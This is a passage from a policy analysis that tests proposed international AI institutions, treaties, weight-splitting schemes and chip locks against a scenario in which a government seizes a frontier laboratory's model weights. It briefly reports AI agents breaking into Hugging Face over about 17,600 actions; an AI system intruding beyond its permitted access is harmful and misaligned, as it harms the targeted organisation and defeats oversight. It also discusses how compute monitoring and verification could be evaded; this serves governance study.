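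All of the proposed institutions can be tested against the same case, in which officials of the host state enter a frontier laboratory with an order that is valid under national law. They take control of the model's weights, change the passwords and tell the staff to keep quiet. An institution would have to detect the seizure quickly and respond in a way that the host state could not simply ignore.

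*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four types of institution that governments might build: a commission to establish scientific agreement, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to give more countries access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The UN's scientific panel already resembles the commission, but it cannot enter a laboratory. The other three would require more from governments. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, though they thought rivals might share an interest in safety.

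### What outsiders could see

Inspectors of an AI agreement would have to confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that the state is not hiding other computing, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists six ways to do this: security features built into chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

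Some of these methods exist today and others are still designs. The table compares the main ones and lists what each would probably reveal about the seized laboratory.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it would reveal about the seizure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | How many AI chips exist and who should have them | Feasible for new chips; older ones are harder to trace | Nothing, unless officials move the chips |
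| Data-centre inspections and cameras | Whether the chips are in place and intact | Cameras are standard, but no international inspectors have access | Perhaps strangers in the building, or a locked door |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large group of chips is working hard | Usable now for rough estimates | Very little, since the model uses the same power under new managers |
| Cloud companies' records | Whether a customer appears to be training a model | Usable now if the company cooperates | A switch from serving customers to training |
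| Network taps | Whether the chips are running the declared model and code | Needs development | A change of model or code, if the taps stay in place |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation the chips have done | Years away | More training than the state declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Who is giving the orders | Usable now | The takeover itself, if somebody talks |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Software can already recognise AI training from signs such as power and network use, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often it would raise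 a false alarm.

Meters inside chips could be more precise. In one design, thousands of security blocks would each count down an allowance and stop the chip when that allowance ran out. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a leading chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

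The staff are therefore the most likely source of news about a seizure. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say that how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A frontier laboratory employs hundreds or thousands of people, and some of them would probably talk even if officials ordered them not to.

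Ansari argues that monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. That standard makes sense for catching a state that wants to hide its cheating. But a government that takes over a laboratory under its own law may willingly announce it, which would leave inspectors with nothing to uncover.

### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency. Trial inspections of data centres would begin only in the plan's fifth phase. Inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. They would find no tampering in the seized laboratory, because its new managers would have no need to touch the racks.

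If the host state refused to let inspectors in, other governments could treat the refusal as evidence of a violation, as they do under the nuclear rules. Inspectors with permanent access could report the refusal the same day. A rule requiring states to declare any change in who controls a listed model would help further, because a secret takeover would then be a breach in itself. But the response would still be slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 but did not report that breach to the Security Council until September 2026. In an AI case, the United States or China could then veto any order against itself.

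A leading state might accept inspectors to learn what its rivals were doing. Washington would gain little from an agency that did not include China, and Belfield warns that safeguards could hold democracies back while others ignore them. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspection for much of the Cold War, so the first arms-control agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. Satellites can count missile silos and find large data centres, but they cannot show who runs a laboratory. The leading states might also demand the exemption that the five recognised nuclear powers have, which would leave most frontier laboratories outside the system.

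Nabil raises a different objection, that governments agree nuclear proliferation is dangerous but disagree about what the long-term risks of AI are. Without an agreed definition of the danger, inspectors would not know what to look for. Ho and colleagues accept that it will be hard to decide which systems to cover, and suggest limiting the organisation to advanced systems that pose global risks. They also suggest rewarding members with access to AI technology or computing power. That might attract a country without a frontier developer, but the United States would mostly be supplying the reward.

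### Certified countries and trade limits

Alternatively, an international body could check how governments regulate AI companies, and leave regulating the companies to the governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries whose laws and regulators met an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. Similarly, in aviation, the US regulator can ban a country's airlines from flying to the United States if that country's safety oversight falls below the international standard.

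Under this plan, national regulators deal with the laboratories, so no foreigner sees a company's secrets. That makes the plan easier for a leading state to accept, but if a government seized a laboratory, the regulator responsible for it would belong to that same government. The organisation would probably learn of the takeover from the press, and would then need time to investigate before withdrawing a certificate.

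A new institution might have no grounds to bind the state. The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, which they define as everything except AI built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. The seized model would arguably still count as civilian because a private company built it, but a successor built by the same staff for the defence ministry would not. They limited the proposal to civilian AI because they expected military agreements to take longer and thought civilian rules could serve as a testing ground for them.

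The trade penalty is the strongest part of the plan. Members could write it into their own laws as a condition of certification, so that it would apply unless a government acted to prevent it. It would not need a Security Council vote. A small state that needed imported chips would have good reason to keep its certificate. The United States would have much less to fear, because punishing it would require its partners to stop buying the AI products they rely on most. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one important state left, others could follow in turn, and the agreement might not survive.

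### A jointly owned laboratory

More ambitiously, several states could own the laboratory from the start. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva, whose member states share its costs and discoveries. Ho and colleagues' safety project would work like this, but they warn that it might struggle to get access to companies' best models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies. The *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes much further, proposing that a single international laboratory do all the most advanced AI work and that governments ban such work everywhere else.

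In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested a different model, based on Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat weighted its members' votes by their investment. The United States began with a 61 per cent share and an American company managed the system, so the country could share the project without losing control of it. The American share later fell as other countries used the satellites more. This model explains better than most why a leading state would sign, because the United States would gain money, sites and chips from its allies and would still lead, at least at first.

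In a joint laboratory, foreign managers and engineers would see the officials come in, so the other owners would know within minutes. The takeover would also be clearly illegal if the host state had promised, as CERN's hosts have, that its police would not enter without permission. But the other owners might still not get the system back. Embassies have the same protection, and Iranian militants occupied the American one in 1979 with their government's backing. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to return the embassy and free the hostages, but the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions. Iran freed the hostages after 444 days, when the United States agreed to release frozen Iranian money, and never returned the building.

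Joint ownership does not guarantee a share of the product either. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10 per cent in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company with its plant in France. After the revolution, Iran and France fell out over money and politics. Iran was left with a claim against the company and never received any enriched uranium.

Nabil thinks a small group of advanced, like-minded countries would run a research centre better than the UN could. They would probably agree more easily on where to put it and whom to hire. But they would also be the host state's allies and might hesitate to punish it.

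### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt the development of such systems, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had the same general aim. The 2025 text would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored building.

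These limits suit a ban on training better than a ban on seizure. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would take about four years to do 10²⁴ operations. But together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. Officials who copied a model of that size could run it for a modest number of users on unmonitored chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025. This would not break the treaty, which is designed to let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues write that controlling use as well as training would require more invasive measures.

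If the officials started training a new model in a data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed, they would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. That much computation would not produce a superintelligence, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. But a host state has 24 hours to admit a special inspection, so the officials could be well past the limit before the team arrived. Inspectors already stationed in the building would probably notice sooner, unless the officials had sent them home.

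The treaty's council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could order a special inspection only if both agreed, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The drafters gave both countries this power because they think no agreement can work without them. The proposed treaty would also let each country run its own checks and see all the information that the treaty's technical staff collect.

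For serious breaches, the draft allows "Protective Actions", including sabotage, air strikes and the seizure of another country's chips. A treaty meant to restrain governments would give them a legal argument for one of the most severe forms of seizure. The draft limits these actions to a last resort and describes them as self-defence under the UN Charter. Few lawyers would accept self-defence as a justification for attacking a state that had not joined the treaty and was still years from building anything dangerous.

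Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign, and that both would first have to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves. In the repeated game between two AI powers, winning the race would then be worth no more than restraint. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with hotlines, notice of large training runs and exchanges of information about data centres. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is close to a hotline.

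A member could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The other members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build a superintelligence. The drafters admit that penalties did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty. Penalties would be even less likely to stop the United States or China, given their armed forces.

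Gathering chips into monitored buildings could also make it easier for a government to take control of its own AI industry. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that would be accepting more state control now to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

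### The proposals put to the Security Council

*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for rules that would apply to states as well as companies. He said "no company and no country" should develop AI able to cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to release. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, as in aviation or nuclear energy.

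A licence's effect on a seizure would depend on who issued it. If it came from a national regulator, the government that took the laboratory could license itself. Insurance would do little, because governments usually cover their own losses and foreign victims can seldom sue them over military activities. Independent experts could be more useful. If they had tested the model before the seizure, they could test it again and perhaps show that the government had removed its safeguards, but they would need the government's permission for the second test.

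Dario Amodei's proposals have a similar gap. Xinhua reported that he wanted ways for states to verify each other's promises, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of AI incidents that matter to global security. Most definitions of an incident would not cover a takeover that went smoothly. But a leading state could sign the narrow promises he suggested without giving up much. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would still apply after a seizure if it bound the state itself.

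In November, António Guterres called for a framework with "credible and independent oversight" of AI. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where the makers of a technology have to answer for it. If a state takes over an AI system from its maker, the overseer has to hold a government to account, and Guterres did not explain how it would do so.

Any overseer would also have to work quickly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that the OpenAI agents which broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in five days. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets unusually short deadlines, but it would still give a government accused of a breach five days to explain itself.

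### Splitting the weights

Since no institution can keep officials out of the building, another approach is to ensure that the building doesn't contain a complete, working system. The United States did something similar with nuclear weapons. It stored many of its bombs in allied countries during the Cold War, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for them that opened only with a code. A host government that seized a bomb would have had to solve a difficult engineering problem before it could use it.

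A developer could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among several countries. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key. For example, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each of five countries holding a different point on the line. Any two countries can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key because infinitely many lines pass through it. With a parabola instead of a line, finding the key takes three countries.

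The mathematics is sound, but there are two practical problems. To train a model, the developer must have the complete weights at some stage, and nobody can prove that it has deleted every copy. To run the model, the chips must decrypt the weights, so officials who control the building might extract them. Some AI chips can already keep data encrypted while they work on it. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of how chips are used, but they warn of severe security problems, and a government that physically holds the chips is the hardest opponent to guard against.

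The weights could also be split physically, with half in New York and half in London. Each word fragment the model wrote would then require a round trip across the Atlantic, which takes about 70 milliseconds. This would limit a single answer to about 14 fragments a second, which is slow but usable. Officials in New York would have only half the model and would need a lot of new training to replace the rest. The developer would face the same problem if London withdrew.

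Foreign customers might prefer an arrangement that protects their access. The developer could leave an encrypted copy in an allied country, with instructions to release the key if the host state cut off the service. But every copy is another target for thieves. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany.

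A leading state's best reason to agree to any of this is commercial. After the June 2026 shutdown, foreign customers have reason to doubt an American promise of uninterrupted access, and they might pay more for a service that Washington could not switch off. But the US government would be giving up a power it had just used. It could also stop a developer from sending weights abroad on its own, because that probably requires an export licence if the government asks for one.

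### Chips that need permission

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's large groups of chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working. Or the leading powers could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if a power left the treaty.

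Renewable approval would have the most direct effect on a seizure. If officials took over the laboratory, the other countries could refuse the next renewal, and the chips would stop when their allowance ran out. With a weekly allowance, the government could use the model on those chips for at most seven days. But it could move the weights to some of the millions of older chips that don't have the lock. The locks would also be a target for hackers. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such shutdown, so that no single country can shut down another's hospitals and banks along with its laboratory.

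China has already shown how it might react. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that the company's H20 chips contained a hidden way to disable them remotely. Nvidia denied it and argued publicly against building kill switches into chips. A government is unlikely to buy chips that a rival can turn off unless the rival accepts the same risk. The United States would have more to lose from accepting it because it has far more chips.

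If the data centres were in third countries without a veto, the hosts could not block a Security Council order, and the great powers would share an interest in getting their machines back. But each power would have to trust the host and believe that its rival had no large data centre at home. Neither the United States nor China has much reason to send its best chips abroad while it has enough electricity to run them itself.

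### Allied control of chipmaking

The countries that make AI chips already have some of the leverage that these proposals would create. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Germany and light sources from its American subsidiary. Japanese companies supply essential chemicals, South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips. The US government has used this supply chain against China since 2022, with Dutch and Japanese help.

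Allies could agree in advance to stop supplying any government that seized a foreign company's AI system. They could learn of an open seizure from the news and stop shipments within days, with no new treaty organisation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the main companies in the supply chain register their factories with a central verifier, which would make it harder for the government to evade the ban. Ansari notes that today's export controls provide no reliable way to check who uses a chip after its sale.

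The threat would be serious for a Gulf state or most European states, but hard to carry out against the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all rely on American military protection. American companies also supply chip designs, design software and some of the machines, so a boycott would soon stop production on both sides. The allies would have to be willing to damage their own industries over a laboratory that wasn't theirs.

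Supporters can reply that the allies don't have to carry out the threat for it to matter. An American president considering whether to cut off foreign customers might hesitate if four governments had promised in writing to delay the next delivery of machines. The threat would be more useful before a seizure than after one, because a shortage of new chips would slow the government's next model over the following months and years but wouldn't stop the chips already running in the seized laboratory.

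The leverage may not last. Ansari expects chipmaking to become less concentrated over roughly the time it would take to develop secure meters and install them in the world's data centres (five and a half to eight years on the estimate above). China is spending heavily on its own supply chain, and the United States is bringing more chip production home. Both have other reasons for doing so, but each new factory also reduces what other countries can withhold from them.
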